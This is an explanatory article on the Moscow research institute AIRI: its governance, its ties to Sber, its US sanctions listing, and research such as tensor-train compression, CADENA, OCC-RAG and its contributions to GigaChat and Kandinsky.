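# The leadership of AIRI, Moscow's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute

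## AIRI's founding, governance and directors

The Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI; in Russian, Институт искусственного интеллекта) is a nonprofit research organisation in Moscow. Its scientists work on language models, robotics, computer vision, and applications of AI in medicine, chemistry and industry. The mathematician Ivan Oseledets runs it as director general (CEO in AIRI's English documents). Its backer is Sber, Russia's largest bank, which was called Sberbank until 2020 and has since built a technology group around its banking business, including a family of large language models called GigaChat. The Russian state holds a majority of Sber's shares, and Russoft's *Sber and Skoltech aim to “set the standards for using AI”* (2021) describes Sber as a "state-controlled financial and digital giant".

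AIRI is separate from the Russian Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, another Moscow body with almost the same name. The two are easy to confuse because both are on the American sanctions list.

### Founding and legal form

The plan for AIRI became public on 3 December 2020. According to ICT.Moscow's *Sberbank plans to open an international Institute of artificial intelligence in Russia* (2020), Sber's head, Herman Gref, announced at the AI Journey conference that the institute would open in January 2021. Sber had invited Jürgen Schmidhuber, a well-known German AI researcher working in Switzerland, to be the institute's honorary director of science. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted Gref as saying that the institute would do interdisciplinary research "to create general artificial intelligence". It would start out as an academic institute,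 with Russian and foreign scientists. AIRI added to Sber's research, and the bank kept its own teams; Gref noted in East-West Digital News' *Sber to launch international AI research institute in Russia* that companies in the Sber group already had more than a thousand AI research projects under way.

AIRI counts 2021 as its first year. Its *Годовой отчёт* (annual report) for 2022 has a chapter on the institute's "second year", and the English edition for 2024, *Annual report*, opens with its fourth. The legal entity was registered on 24 December 2020, three weeks after Gref's speech, and the institute started work in 2021. The registration date comes from the Russian company register entry, as reproduced by OpenSanctions, a database that combines sanctions lists with company registers. The second and third digits of the registration number, 1207700493978, also give the year of the entry (20),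 and the next two give the region (77, Moscow).

AIRI's legal entity is an autonomous nonprofit organisation (ANO), a Russian legal form with no close English equivalent. The opening article of Платформа НТИ's *Устав* (2026), the charter of an unrelated technology body with the same form, gives a fair summary: an ANO has no members, its founders set it up with voluntary contributions of property, and it pursues socially useful aims. It also has no shares, so it has no shareholders and pays no dividends. Under Russia's Civil Code, the property the founders contribute becomes the organisation's.

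Under the Civil Code, the founders can still approve the charter, manage the organisation as the charter provides, and appoint its chief executive. They can also set up a standing board, but they don't have to. The ANO Платформа НТИ, for example, has a supervisory council, which approved its charter in March 2026. To know who controls an ANO, one therefore needs the names of its founders and the text of its charter.

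AIRI has a charter. Its *Политика обработки персональных данных* (2026), a policy on personal data, cites the charter among the rules that bind the institute. The director general approved the policy by executive order on 13 March 2026, as a chief executive normally would, so the approval doesn't show whether AIRI has a board. The table of contents of the 2024 annual report, which is more than a hundred pages long, covers the mission, values, group leaders, managers, research, press coverage and partners, but has no chapter on founders, a supervisory or scientific board, or finance. The register data in OpenSanctions list directors general but no founder.

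The evidence that Sber founded AIRI is therefore circumstantial, though strong. Gref presented the institute as the bank's own project three weeks before the registration, and one of AIRI's directors general has been a Sber vice president. The US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC) also lists AIRI's legal form as "State-Owned Enterprise", which is literally wrong because an ANO has no owner. OFAC may have been thinking of the state-controlled bank behind AIRI, but it gives no reasoning, so the label deserves little weight. None of this evidence shows whether Sber founded AIRI alone or with others.

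### The directors general

The register data list three directors general: Maksim Eremenko, Leonid Zhukov and Oseledets. The data give no terms of office, and the surnames are in Russian alphabetical order, so the list does not show who succeeded whom.

*Experts from 15 countries discuss future of artificial intelligence*, an Electronics Media report on a regional session of AI Journey, lists Eremenko as vice president and director of AI and machine-learning development at Sberbank. For Zhukov, the register data contain only a name and title.

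Oseledets was a researcher at AIRI before he ran it. *Ivan Oseledets*, his speaker biography for the quantum technologies conference ICQT-2025, describes him as a research scientist at the institute and also lists a Skoltech directorship that he took up in 2021. The biography was evidently out of date by then, because he had already signed AIRI's annual report for 2024 as CEO. He therefore became CEO between 2021 and the signing of that report.

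### Oseledets's career

Oseledets is an academic, and nothing in his published biographies suggests a career in banking or corporate management. He graduated from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 2006. He defended his Candidate of Sciences degree, roughly a PhD, at the Institute of Numerical Mathematics of the Russian Academy of Sciences in 2007, and earned a Doctor of Sciences there in 2012. Russian academics usually take this higher degree much later in life. He works in numerical mathematics, particularly on ways of compressing very large arrays of numbers. In 2013 he joined the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech), a graduate university in Moscow, as an associate professor. He became a full professor in 2019 and director of its Center for Artificial Intelligence Technology in 2021.

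Another speaker biography, Startup Village's *Ivan Oseledets*, credits him with more than 200 articles and 20 doctoral students. His prizes include the Russian president's prize for young scientists and an outstanding-paper prize from SIAM, the American society for applied mathematics. According to the same biography, he is also dean of the Faculty of Artificial Intelligence at Moscow State University.

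He also remains at Skoltech. When the Russian government gave letters of appreciation to AI researchers in February 2026, Skoltech (2026) listed him among the recipients as head of its Laboratory of Computational Intelligence. AIRI's annual report also calls his research group at the institute "Computational Intelligence", which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how separate the two groups are.

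Oseledets also sits on the science council of the AI Alliance, an association of large Russian technology and industrial companies. Sber is prominent in the alliance, and Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, spoke for it in a July 2026 statement (AI Alliance, 2026). But the council's chair is Alexander Krainov of Yandex, the search company that is Sber's main domestic rival in AI. Skoltech expected the council to bring together the research community's positions on AI and draft recommendations on supporting research. The organisers chose members partly for their students' papers at major AI conferences, according to Skoltech. Anton Konushin, who leads a group at AIRI, is also a member, so the institute has at least two people on the council.

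These posts could limit Sber's influence over Oseledets. He has a professorship, a laboratory and a deanship to fall back on, and a scientific reputation that predates AIRI, so he would have less to lose by displeasing the bank than a director general who had spent his whole career there. The posts don't make him as independent of the Russian state, which runs Moscow State University and whose officials hand out the honours.

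### Managers, laboratories and staff

The management page of the 2024 report lists twelve people. Oseledets is first, followed by Maksim Kuznetsov, director of strategic development and partnerships; Anton Rizaev, chief financial officer; Olga Surovegina, who handles partnerships in science and technology; Stepan Mamontov, head of scientific development; and the heads of personnel, communications, computing, law, projects, accounting and purchasing. The page lists no scientific director, honorary or otherwise, which suggests that the role Sber once offered to Schmidhuber has no successor. The Russian edition, AIRI's *Годовой отчёт* for 2024, titles the same page "leaders of functional areas". Only Oseledets is on both this page and the list of research group leaders, so if anyone below the founders takes part in both scientific and administrative decisions, it is probably him.

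The list of group leaders has 31 names. Four of them head units that the report calls laboratories:

| Head | Laboratory |
|---|---|
| Andrey Kuznetsov | FusionBrain |
| Dmitry Dylov | AGI Med (in Russian, "Strong AI in medicine") |
| Aleksandr Panov | Cognitive AI Systems |
| Aleksandr Gorban | AI, Data Analysis and Modeling |

The other group leaders include Oleg Rogov, whose group on reliable and secure systems is the closest thing to a safety team on the list, and Elena Tutubalina, whose group works on language processing for specialised domains.

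Several of these people have a second employer. Evgeny Burnaev leads AIRI's group on "learnable intelligence" and is also Skoltech's vice president for AI development. Alexander Panchenko heads a group at AIRI and a language-processing laboratory at Skoltech. Semen Budennyy is the clearest case of overlap with Sber. AIRI lists him as leader of its group on the design of new materials, while his profile on a Springer Nature site for researchers, *About Semen Budennyy*, describes him as head of research and development at Sber AI and "scientific consultant" at AIRI. Joint appointments are common in AI research everywhere, and these show only that AIRI is not fully separate from Skoltech and Sber. Going by these examples, AIRI shares at least as many senior scientists with Skoltech as with Sber.

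Oseledets writes in the report that the institute doubled in size in 2024, to more than 200 people, many of whom had come to Russia from abroad to join. In September 2026, AIRI's website still listed 266 employees and 36 research groups. These figures appear beside publication counts for 2024, so they probably date from 2025, and the current numbers may differ. All these figures come from AIRI itself and are not always consistent. For example, the report lists 236 publications for 2024 in its English edition and 221 in its Russian edition.

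### The American and Taiwanese listings

On 23 August 2024 the United States put AIRI on the SDN list, its main sanctions list, which blocks assets and bars Americans from nearly all dealings with those named. The U.S. Treasury's announcement, *As Russia Feels Effects of Multilateral Sanctions Campaign, Treasury Takes Further Action*, covered nearly 400 people and organisations, including more than 60 Russian technology and defence companies. AIRI was listed under Executive Order 14024, which lets the Treasury sanction anyone who operates, or has operated, in the technology sector of the Russian economy. This criterion requires no link to the armed forces, so doing AI research in Moscow is more or less enough to meet it.

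The Treasury adds only that AIRI does research in AI and "has developed neural networks related to unmanned vehicles". It names no vehicle, project or customer. Some other entries on the list are much more specific. For a company called Uraldronzavod, the Treasury cites a drone that the Russian defence ministry uses, and for the similarly named Academy of Sciences institute, a leading researcher's talk on robotic systems at a military forum.

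AIRI's report on 2024 contains work that fits the Treasury's phrase. One team built a model that steers a mobile robot around moving obstacles, tested it on a real machine and presented it at ICRA, a leading robotics conference. Another team improved object detection in laser-scanner data, which AIRI considers useful for self-driving vehicles and warehouses. Both projects were published openly and have civilian uses, but an army could use them too. The Treasury may have meant something else, but its sentence could describe such research, so it is weak evidence of military work.

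The listing has severe legal effects, whatever the evidence behind it. It freezes any AIRI property that is in the United States or held by Americans. Unless OFAC grants a licence or an exemption applies, Americans may not give AIRI funds, goods or services, or receive them from it. An American company could not sell it cloud computing, for instance. People elsewhere may not cause an American to break these rules, and foreign banks risk sanctions themselves if they handle significant transactions for Russia's military-industrial base. The U.S. Treasury had already designated Sberbank by then. Under OFAC's rules, an entity is blocked automatically if blocked persons own at least half of it, but nobody owns an ANO, so Sberbank's designation would not clearly have blocked AIRI without this separate listing.

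Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs also includes AIRI on its export-control list. According to OpenSanctions, the list covers entities whose end uses raise concerns about weapons of mass destruction or other military applications.

### Three senses of "independent"

AIRI calls itself a scientific nonprofit. The AI Alliance's text *Sberbank Summarized the Company's Research Activities in 2025* calls it Sber's "research partner", which suggests that the two are separate. Whether they are depends on the kind of independence meant. An institute is legally independent if it is its own legal entity and no company owns it. It is financially independent if no single funder could close it by withdrawing. It is independent in its research if its scientists choose which problems to study and may publish results that the backer would rather not see. AIRI claims something like this last kind when it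 lists "scientific freedom" among its values. One can test that claim only by examining AIRI's research programme and its dealings with Sber.

AIRI is independent in legal form. It has its own registration, charter, director general and finance staff, and no shares that Sber could hold. This independence is limited, because the founders of an ANO appoint its chief executive and can control it through the charter without owning any of it. If Sber is the sole founder, as seems likely, it can replace Oseledets. A Sber vice president has served as director general, which is consistent with Sber having this control.

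AIRI has published little about its funding. It works with industrial companies such as KAMAZ Digital and Sibur Digital, and some of them may pay for projects. But AIRI also says it gives research grants and student scholarships, and an institute with a few hundred staff that can afford to do so very likely has a large and patient backer. Sber is the obvious candidate. Although "openness and transparency" is another of AIRI's stated values, its annual report for 2024 has no chapter on how much Sber pays, how long it has promised to pay, or what share of the budget comes from anyone else. Without such figures, there is no good reason to consider AIRI financially independent of Sber.

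## AIRI's research and what its leaders mean by strong AI

AIRI's stated mission is "to create universal AI systems that solve real-world problems". Oseledets goes further in his opening letter to the annual report for 2024, writing that the institute and its partners are "bringing AGI closer". AGI is artificial general intelligence, which Russians usually call strong AI.

A specialised model does one kind of task well, and its developers can tailor the training data and surrounding software to that task. A universal system handles many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each, as today's large chatbots already do. A strong AI would do most intellectual tasks a person can, including ones it wasn't trained for. So AIRI could fulfil its mission without getting near strong AI, and could publish excellent specialised models without building a universal system.

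### From AGI to "applied AGI"

In slides for a 2023 talk, which AIRI has put online, Oseledets followed the American computer scientist John McCarthy in defining AI as the technology of creating intelligent machines, and told his audience to distinguish it from AGI. But in the 2024 report he writes of "applied AGI", a concept he bases on scientific validity and benefit to business. AIRI's Russian edition has the same phrase (прикладной AGI), so it isn't a translation error.

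The report divides applied AGI into five areas. Multimodality means handling text, images, sound and other data. Agency covers reasoning, planning and cooperation between agents, and embodiment covers robots. A world model holds knowledge about how things work and can forecast what will happen. The fifth area, compute and data, covers cheaper training and storage. These are reasonable ingredients for a general system. But the report's tests of success are papers in leading conferences and journals, transfer of ideas into products, and a customer who has worked out the business case. These tests don't measure generality, because a narrow model could pass them all.

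Dmitry Dylov's AGI Med laboratory uses "AGI" loosely in its name, since one of its main results for 2024, Moonshot, is a good but specialised model. It drafts the findings and conclusion of a chest X-ray report and outlines the diseased areas. An early version came second in one international competition and fifth in another. Aleksandr Panov, another laboratory head, uses plainer terms on his professional page. He describes his work at AIRI as research on agents and on "neurosymbolic" architectures, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, for planning and learning.

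The looser usage also appears outside AIRI. A speaker quoted by ITMO, a university in St Petersburg, expected "strong AI systems, including professional ones", which would handle various tasks within an industry and stay up to date by learning. A medical system could be strong AI in that sense even if it couldn't do work in other fields, such as law.

Oseledets, AIRI's director general, gives no date for strong AI in any of these statements. In October 2026 he told Vedomosti, a Russian business newspaper, that Russia could draw level with China in foundation models by the end of 2027. In the same interview, which ran in the paper's partner section, he mentioned strong AI only as one of the things that Russia's school of mathematics and physics is turning towards. The meaning has shifted, though. Gref had presented general AI as the institute's purpose, and by 2024 its director was describing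 a portfolio of applied research. AIRI's website describes a journey towards "more and more universal intelligent systems" without specifying an endpoint.

For 2024, AIRI counts 66 papers at A* conferences and 25 at A conferences, the top two grades in a widely used computer science ranking, and 59 papers in journals in the top quarter of their fields. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, accepted 17 papers. The English edition gives a total of 236 publications, so nearly two thirds appeared in these stronger venues. That is a lot for an institute of about 200 people, and decent evidence that reviewers elsewhere find the work sound. The figures are little help in judging AIRI's work on strong AI, since most papers at such conferences concern narrower problems.

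### Low rank and the tensor train

The clearest theme in Oseledets's agenda is doing more with less computing. He told Vedomosti that Russia should look for clever ways to optimise, that many uses don't need huge models, and that small models and teams of agents can make up for scarce hardware. He had spent his career on the mathematics of compression before he ran AIRI, though sanctions and tight budgets would push any Russian director in the same direction.

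The basic idea fits in a 3×3 table. A table has rank one if every row is a multiple of a single row. Suppose someone knows that a table has rank one, but has only its first row and first column:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Row 2 | 1 | ? | ? |
| Row 3 | 3 | ? | ? |

Each missing entry equals the known entry in its row times the known entry in its column, divided by the corner entry where the known row and column cross. The bottom right entry is 3 × 6 ÷ 2 = 9. The same rule gives 2 and 3 for the rest of row 2, and 6 for the last gap. Five numbers therefore determine all nine entries. In a table with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, 1,999 numbers would determine all one million.

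A table of rank r needs r rows and r columns. The corner becomes the r × r block where they cross, and dividing by the corner becomes multiplying by the inverse of that block. Mathematicians call this a skeleton decomposition. *Deep Inverse Rosenblatt Transport for Structural Reliability Analysis* (2025), which applies such methods to structural safety, stresses that its efficiency depends critically on the choice of rows and columns.

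Real data have low rank only approximately, so the known entries carry errors. In the small table, if the 6 in the first row is off by 0.1, the rebuilt 9 is off by 3 × 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.15. If the corner were 0.02 instead of 2, the same error would make the rebuilt value off by 15. A good choice of rows and columns therefore has a crossing block whose inverse is small. A common rule is to look for the block with the largest determinant in absolute value.

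Arrays with more dimensions get out of hand quickly. One with 10 dimensions of size 10 has 10 billion entries. The tensor train, the format for which Oseledets is best known, replaces such an array with a chain of ten small blocks, one per dimension. To recover an entry, one takes from each block the matrix that belongs to the entry's position in that dimension, and multiplies the ten matrices in order:

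A(i₁, i₂, …, i₁₀) = G₁(i₁) × G₂(i₂) × … × G₁₀(i₁₀)

The rank is the size of these matrices. At rank 5, the first and last blocks each hold ten strips of 5 numbers, or 50 numbers. Each of the eight blocks between them holds ten 5 × 5 matrices, or 250 numbers. The total is 2 × 50 + 8 × 250 = 2,100.

An array compresses this way only if it has low rank, at least roughly, which an array of random numbers would not. The textbook way of finding the blocks also needs every entry of the original array, which is a practical problem. A method called TT-cross avoids this by reading only selected rows and columns, as in the small table.

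Neural networks consist largely of tables of numbers, so a similar approach applies to them. Oseledets co-authored SparseGrad, a 2024 method for adapting a large language model to a new task. It uses a tensor decomposition to find a representation in which only about 1% of a layer's parameters need training. According to AIRI's report, it outperformed LoRA, the standard method for adapting models with less computation, on models including Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, while using the same amount of memory. Oseledets and colleagues also found they could replace 5–10% of the layers in some language models with a simple linear step without much effect on results. Such work reduces the computation needed to train or run any model, including strong AI, but doesn't by itself make a model more general.

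### The Tyrtyshnikov conjecture

In 2026 an AIRI researcher helped settle one case of a 1997 conjecture by Sergei Goreinov, Evgeny Tyrtyshnikov and Nickolai Zamarashkin about tables of real numbers whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. They proposed that if such a table has n rows and k columns, one can always pick k rows that form a square block whose inverse stretches no vector by a factor of more than √n.

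Sengupta and Pautov (2026), in *On the submatrices with the best-bounded inverses*, proved this for tables with two columns and any number of rows. The only nontrivial case proved before then had four rows and two columns. The earlier bound for two columns was √(2n − 3), so for a table with 100 rows the new result lowers the bound from about 14 to 10. Sengupta and Pautov also constructed tables in which no pair of rows gives a bound below √n, so √n is the best possible bound.

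Their proof works up from smaller tables to larger ones. If some row is short enough, they delete it, rescale the rest and apply the result for n − 1 rows. If every row is long, they assume that no pair of rows meets the bound and use this to build an n × n matrix with only positive entries. Such a matrix must have one largest eigenvalue, here 2/n, with all the others strictly smaller in size. But this matrix also has a second eigenvalue of at least 2/n, so the assumption must be false.

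The proof shows that a good pair exists but doesn't give a fast way to find it. A few months later, Sun (2026) gave a shorter proof and an algorithm that finds such a pair by reading the table once, in *Selecting 2 × 2 submatrices with optimally bounded inverses*. Sun, who works at a Max Planck institute in Magdeburg, confirms that the two-column case is settled. A symmetry between k and n − k also settles the cases with one or two fewer columns than rows. The conjecture is still open for every k from 3 to n − 3.

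The paper is a nice piece of pure mathematics in the director's own field. It gives a sharper error bound for approximations of rank two, and contains no neural network, algorithm or experiment. Compressing a neural network usually takes much higher ranks, so the result is a long way from making chatbots faster. The Russian press nevertheless presented it as a practical advance. Ferra.ru reported in the headline of *В институте AIRI нашли способ ускорить работу нейросетей без потери качества* (2026) that AIRI had found a way to speed up neural networks without loss of quality, and Izvestia's article made much the same claim. Ferra.ru also cites Mikhail Pautov, a senior researcher at the institute, as saying that the method could make chatbots and search engines more efficient.

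### CADENA and OCC-RAG

When Vedomosti asked for measurable results from the agenda of efficiency, Oseledets named two projects. The first, CADENA, is joint work by Anton Konushin's team, AIRI's FusionBrain laboratory and Sber. *CADENA* (Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues, 2026) addresses a common problem in engineering. A scan of a machine part is only a surface made of triangles, so an engineer can't widen a hole in it or lengthen a bracket. CADENA turns the surface into computer-aided design (CAD) code that the engineer can edit.

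CADENA builds the part one operation at a time, whereas most earlier systems wrote the whole program at once. At each step, the software draws the target in green and the current build in red from eight viewpoints, so that missing material shows up green and excess material red. A vision-language model receives this picture and a hint about where to work, then writes the next operation, such as extruding a shape or rounding an edge. The software carries out the operation and repeats the process for up to 20 steps, then returns whichever stage overlapped most with the target.

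The team started from Qwen2-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it on about 20 million synthetic steps, then used reinforcement learning on some 4,000 parts, rewarding it for overlap with the target.

Oseledets said that CADENA recovered 91% of volume on a test called BenchCAD, against 71% for leading foreign models and 75% for specialised ones. These figures match the paper's, and measure the volume shared by the model's shape and the correct one as a percentage of the total volume the two cover. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the best general model, at 71%; the others scored 63% or less. But Kabisov and colleagues warn against reading the comparison as a ranking. The rival models received one image with four views of the part. CADENA received the full 3D shape and chose its final answer by comparing its attempts with that shape, which the test also uses for scoring.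 When Anthropic let Claude Opus 5 use tools and more computing, its score rose from 37% to 82%. Oseledets told Vedomosti that his comparisons held only for certain tasks and tests, but he didn't mention the difference in inputs, which matters most here.

The comparisons with other CAD systems are fairer. On 3,396 real mechanical parts that the team collected, CADENA scored 67.0 out of 100 for how well the surfaces matched. The next best system, CADFit, scored 54.8 but did better on gears and bearings. CADENA was soon overtaken. In November 2026, *CADMAGEDDON* reported overlaps of 89% for CADENA, 92% for a system called CADFather and 98% for its own system, on 56 parts from the same collection.

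CADENA is good specialised work. A general agent also needs to act, look at the result and correct course, but this model can do so only to write CAD operations.

The second project, OCC-RAG, is a pair of small language models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, that answer questions from a text the user supplies. In *OCC-RAG*, Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026) wanted models that combine facts from several passages, follow the text even where it contradicts their training, and decline to answer when the text isn't enough. If the text states that Charles de Gaulle was elected the first US president, the model should answer "Charles de Gaulle" when asked who was. This is useful to a company that asks about its own current rules, because it wants the answer in the document rather than something the model learned years ago.

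The team, with Oseledets as corresponding author, began with two of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models and trained them on about 3.25 million synthetic questions. Larger models wrote the questions and the worked reasoning. Training took 17 hours for the smaller model and 28 for the larger, on eight Nvidia H100 processors, which is tiny by the standards of the field. The scores below are percentages, and the Qwen3 models had their slower "thinking" mode switched on:

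| Model | Combining facts (MuSiQue) | Sticking to the text (ConFiQA) | Declining to answer (MuSiQue-Un) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC-RAG 0.6B | 36.6 | 79.9 | 86.9 |
| OCC-RAG 1.7B | 38.2 | 81.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 30.7 | 70.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.5 | 74.1 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 45.6 | 78.3 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 49.3 | 75.8 | 87.0 |

Oseledets said that the OCC-RAG models match models two to six times their size and beat Qwen on ConFiQA. The ConFiQA claim holds against every Qwen3 model tested, up to 32 billion parameters. The claim about size is weaker on tasks that require combining facts, where the larger OCC-RAG model beats Qwen3 4B only when Qwen's thinking mode is off. OCC-RAG may also have had an advantage on MuSiQue, because the team built its harder training questions from paragraphs in that benchmark's training set.

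Even so, this project supports Oseledets's agenda better than the other recent ones, because training both models took less than two days in total on eight processors and clearly improved their performance on a useful task. It is also nearly the opposite of a universal system, since the team got this gain by choosing one task and training the models not to use their world knowledge.

Neither paper lists AIRI on its title page. CADENA's affiliations include FusionBrain and two universities, and OCC-RAG lists only "OCC Team" and a private email address for Oseledets. The American sanctions may be the reason, but that is a guess.

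### Robot memory and research agents

Two other projects are closer in subject to strong AI. AIRI and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology built MIKASA-Robo, a set of tests for robot memory. Many robot controllers act only on what the camera currently shows, so they fail when a task depends on something out of sight. For example, a robot that has watched a ball go under one of three cups has to remember which cup. According to Panov, whose laboratory worked on the tests, the set has 32 object-handling tasks, and ICLR, another leading AI conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

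His laboratory has also worked on a remedy, a model called ELMUR with a separate memory that it can update and overwrite. By Panov's account, ELMUR can use information from up to 100,000 times further back than its normal attention window, and it nearly doubled performance on robot handling tasks.

Any general agent would need this kind of memory, so the work is more directly relevant to strong AI than CADENA is. However, a benchmark only measures an ability. Results on MIKASA-Robo would be evidence of progress if one system did well across the different kinds of memory it tests and then succeeded at tasks outside the benchmark.

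The most ambitious of the projects is a system of research agents that AIRI built with ITMO and Innopolis, a university near Kazan. Oseledets told Vedomosti that, given a problem, the system can study the literature, run experiments on cloud servers and write a paper in a specified format. He also suggested it could help with peer review, for instance by screening submissions. A system that could do research reliably in many fields would be serious evidence of progress towards strong AI, because research draws on so many different skills.

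Oseledets gave no success rate, no comparison with other systems and no example of a finding the agents had made. His description could fit agents that produce results worth publishing or agents that only produce documents in the form of a paper, which is much easier. He also said that people are still needed at least to propose hypotheses, look for patterns and make sense of results. If so, the agents do the routine work of research while scientists do the hardest thinking, which would make the agents a broad and possibly very useful tool, but not strong AI.

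## How AIRI works with Sber and what it contributes to GigaChat

Sber's best-known AI product is GigaChat, a name that covers both the language models and the assistant built around them. AIRI scientists helped make the assistant's image generator, but AIRI's only documented work on the language models is testing them.

### Who builds GigaChat

The fullest account of who makes the models is *GigaChat Family* (2025), a technical paper by the GigaChat team. The team gives SaluteDevices, a company in the Sber group, as its only affiliation. It trained its models from scratch and designed them for Russian, although nearly two thirds of the web text in the training data was English. The first open version has 20 billion parameters but uses only about 3.3 billion at a time, because a router sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. Stronger versions (Lite, Pro and MAX)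 were closed.

The second generation dates from early 2025. Later that year Sber openly released two more models, GigaChat Ultra Preview and GigaChat Lightning, followed by GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in July 2026. Sber presented the newest generation, GigaChat 4 and GigaChat 4 37B, on 26 November 2026, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026).

Sber designed GigaChat 4 to work as an agent. *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (ITWeb, 2026), Sber's launch text, describes how the model plans a task, calls other programs, checks the result and corrects mistakes, over several hours and more than a hundred steps if necessary. The model can take in a million tokens at once, or 2,000 to 2,500 pages, and anyone may use or modify it for free. In Sber's own tests, it scored 86 points for conversation in Russian, against 82 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.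 Sber compared it with Chinese models and one French model, but no American ones.

Sber takes the credit for all this. *Сбер представил GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026), an advertisement for the July model in В городе N, attributes the architecture to Sber's team, and the launch text for GigaChat 4 doesn't mention AIRI. Companies rarely share credit in advertising, so the technical paper is better evidence of who contributed.

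### AIRI's part in the language models

AIRI could be tied to a Sber model in four ways, and only the first two would mean that its science had gone into the model:

| Tie | GigaChat language models | Kandinsky image and video models |
|---|---|---|
| AIRI scientists co-authored the model | No evidence | Yes, Kandinsky 3 |
| Sber used AIRI's research | Yes, for testing | No separate evidence |
| People with posts at both | None identified | Denis Dimitrov |
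| Shared branding | None | FusionBrain |

*GigaChat Family* names 33 contributors and what each of them did, from data collection to evaluation. None of them is on AIRI's lists of group leaders and managers. The acknowledgements thank Sergey Markov, who runs GigaChat's research, and Andrey Belevtsev, a Sber senior vice president, but not AIRI. One possible link to AIRI is Stanislav Pyatkin, who worked on GigaChat's fine-tuning data and may be the "S. Pyatkin" who wrote a 2024 paper with Oseledets on marking neural networks so that owners can recognise stolen copies. Other junior AIRI researchers could be among the 33, since *GigaChat Family* gives no individual affiliations.

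When Vedomosti asked Oseledets for measurable results, he named CADENA and OCC-RAG rather than any contribution to GigaChat.

AIRI's documented contribution to GigaChat is in testing. Its researchers worked with colleagues from SberDevices and Sber AI to make MERA, a set of Russian-language tests for language models. The GigaChat team used MERA to compare its models with foreign ones. GigaChat 2 MAX scored 0.670 overall, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.642 but slightly behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The human score was 0.852. Some people worked on both the tests and the model, including Alena Fenogenova, who is the first author of the MERA paper and coordinated research for the GigaChat paper. This overlap is a conflict of interest, though a common one in AI, and the scores don't look rigged in GigaChat's favour.

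AIRI also tested GigaChat on BABILong, a benchmark in which models answer questions using a few facts scattered through a long text. Yury Kuratov's team examined models after each of three training stages: on short texts, on long texts, and on examples of good answers. By AIRI's account, the last stage worked well for texts under 16,000 tokens but not well enough for long ones. Developers seldom release partly trained models, so the GigaChat team probably gave AIRI special access.

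It is less clear whether Sber acted on the result. *GigaChat Family* describes checking long-text ability with two other tests, PassKey and LongBench. Kuratov's team found that most models effectively used only 10–20% of the text length their developers advertised, which would mean 100,000 to 200,000 tokens for a million-token model like GigaChat 4. Models have improved since 2024 and GigaChat 4 may do much better, but Sber's launch text gives only the length and no score on a long-text test.

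AIRI also uses GigaChat in some of its own work. Ilya Makarov's group built InsideOut, an assistant based on GigaChat and GPT-3.5 that takes basic emotions into account when composing replies. AIRI reports that this improved emotion recognition by 12–20%, but the quality of empathic replies by at most 3.9%. The work may give Sber ideas for its assistant, but it doesn't contribute to the underlying model.

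### Kandinsky and FusionBrain

AIRI scientists helped build Kandinsky, Sber's family of image and video generators. The 2024 paper on Kandinsky 3, which AIRI counts among its own publications, has twelve authors, including Andrey Kuznetsov, head of AIRI's FusionBrain laboratory, and Denis Dimitrov, a scientific adviser at the institute. Kandinsky 3 starts with random noise in a compressed form of the picture and removes it step by step, following the user's description. The team also trained a faster version that needs only four steps, and extended the model to fill in missing parts of pictures, blend images and make videos.

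GigaChat's Telegram bot could use Kandinsky to make pictures for users, and *GigaChat Family* cites the Kandinsky 3 paper for this feature. So people at AIRI helped make something that GigaChat's users see, but there is no evidence that they built the model that writes its answers.

It is hard to say how much of Kandinsky is AIRI's work, because Dimitrov had roles at both Sber and AIRI. prog.world's *GIGA R&D DAY*, which gives the programme of a Sber event, lists him as leader of the Kandinsky project and scientific consultant at AIRI. Semen Budennyy of Sber AI has a similar dual role. At the same event, Oseledets and Markov sat on a panel about how Russia could overtake its Western competitors. Dual roles and joint panels make it easy for the two organisations to share ideas, but they don't show which ideas were shared.

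AIRI and Sber also share branding. FusionBrain is the name of AIRI's laboratory and of the website where, The Jakarta Post (2023) reported, users could try Kandinsky Video after Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank presented it. AIRI later prepared a challenge called Emotional FusionBrain 4.0 for Sber's AI Journey contest. A shared name is much weaker evidence of AIRI's involvement than a list of authors. Sber's launch text for the November 2026 version, Kandinsky 6.5, doesn't mention AIRI, so the institute's role in the newest models is unclear.

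### The medical assistant

Oseledets cites a medical system as an example of useful cooperation with Sber. He told Vedomosti that AIRI organised conversations between doctors in which one played a patient with a particular diagnosis. The team collected about 2,000 chains of reasoning this way and used them to build a system with six stages and 16 agents. By 2025 it was running at SberHealth, Sber's health service.

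AIRI's report on 2024 describes what seems to be the same project or an earlier version of it. AIRI and SberMedAI, Sber's medical AI company, used GigaChat to build an assistant for the SberHealth app. The assistant suggests a preliminary diagnosis, refers the patient to a suitable specialist, and explains test results and doctors' reports. The developers also added safety filters. In this project, AIRI contributed to a Sber product built on GigaChat, rather than to the training of GigaChat itself.

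Role play has advantages over medical records as a source of data. Records usually contain a doctor's conclusions but leave out much of the reasoning, such as why the doctor asked one question before another or dropped a first guess. Role play also puts no real patient's privacy at risk, and because the acted patient has a known diagnosis, the team can check whether a chain of reasoning reaches it.

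But a doctor playing a patient knows which symptoms matter and how to describe them, while real patients forget things, have several illnesses at once, or worry about the wrong symptom. Two thousand chains is also a small number for medicine. Spread evenly over 200 conditions, they would give ten examples of each, and mistakes do the most harm when a condition is rare but dangerous.

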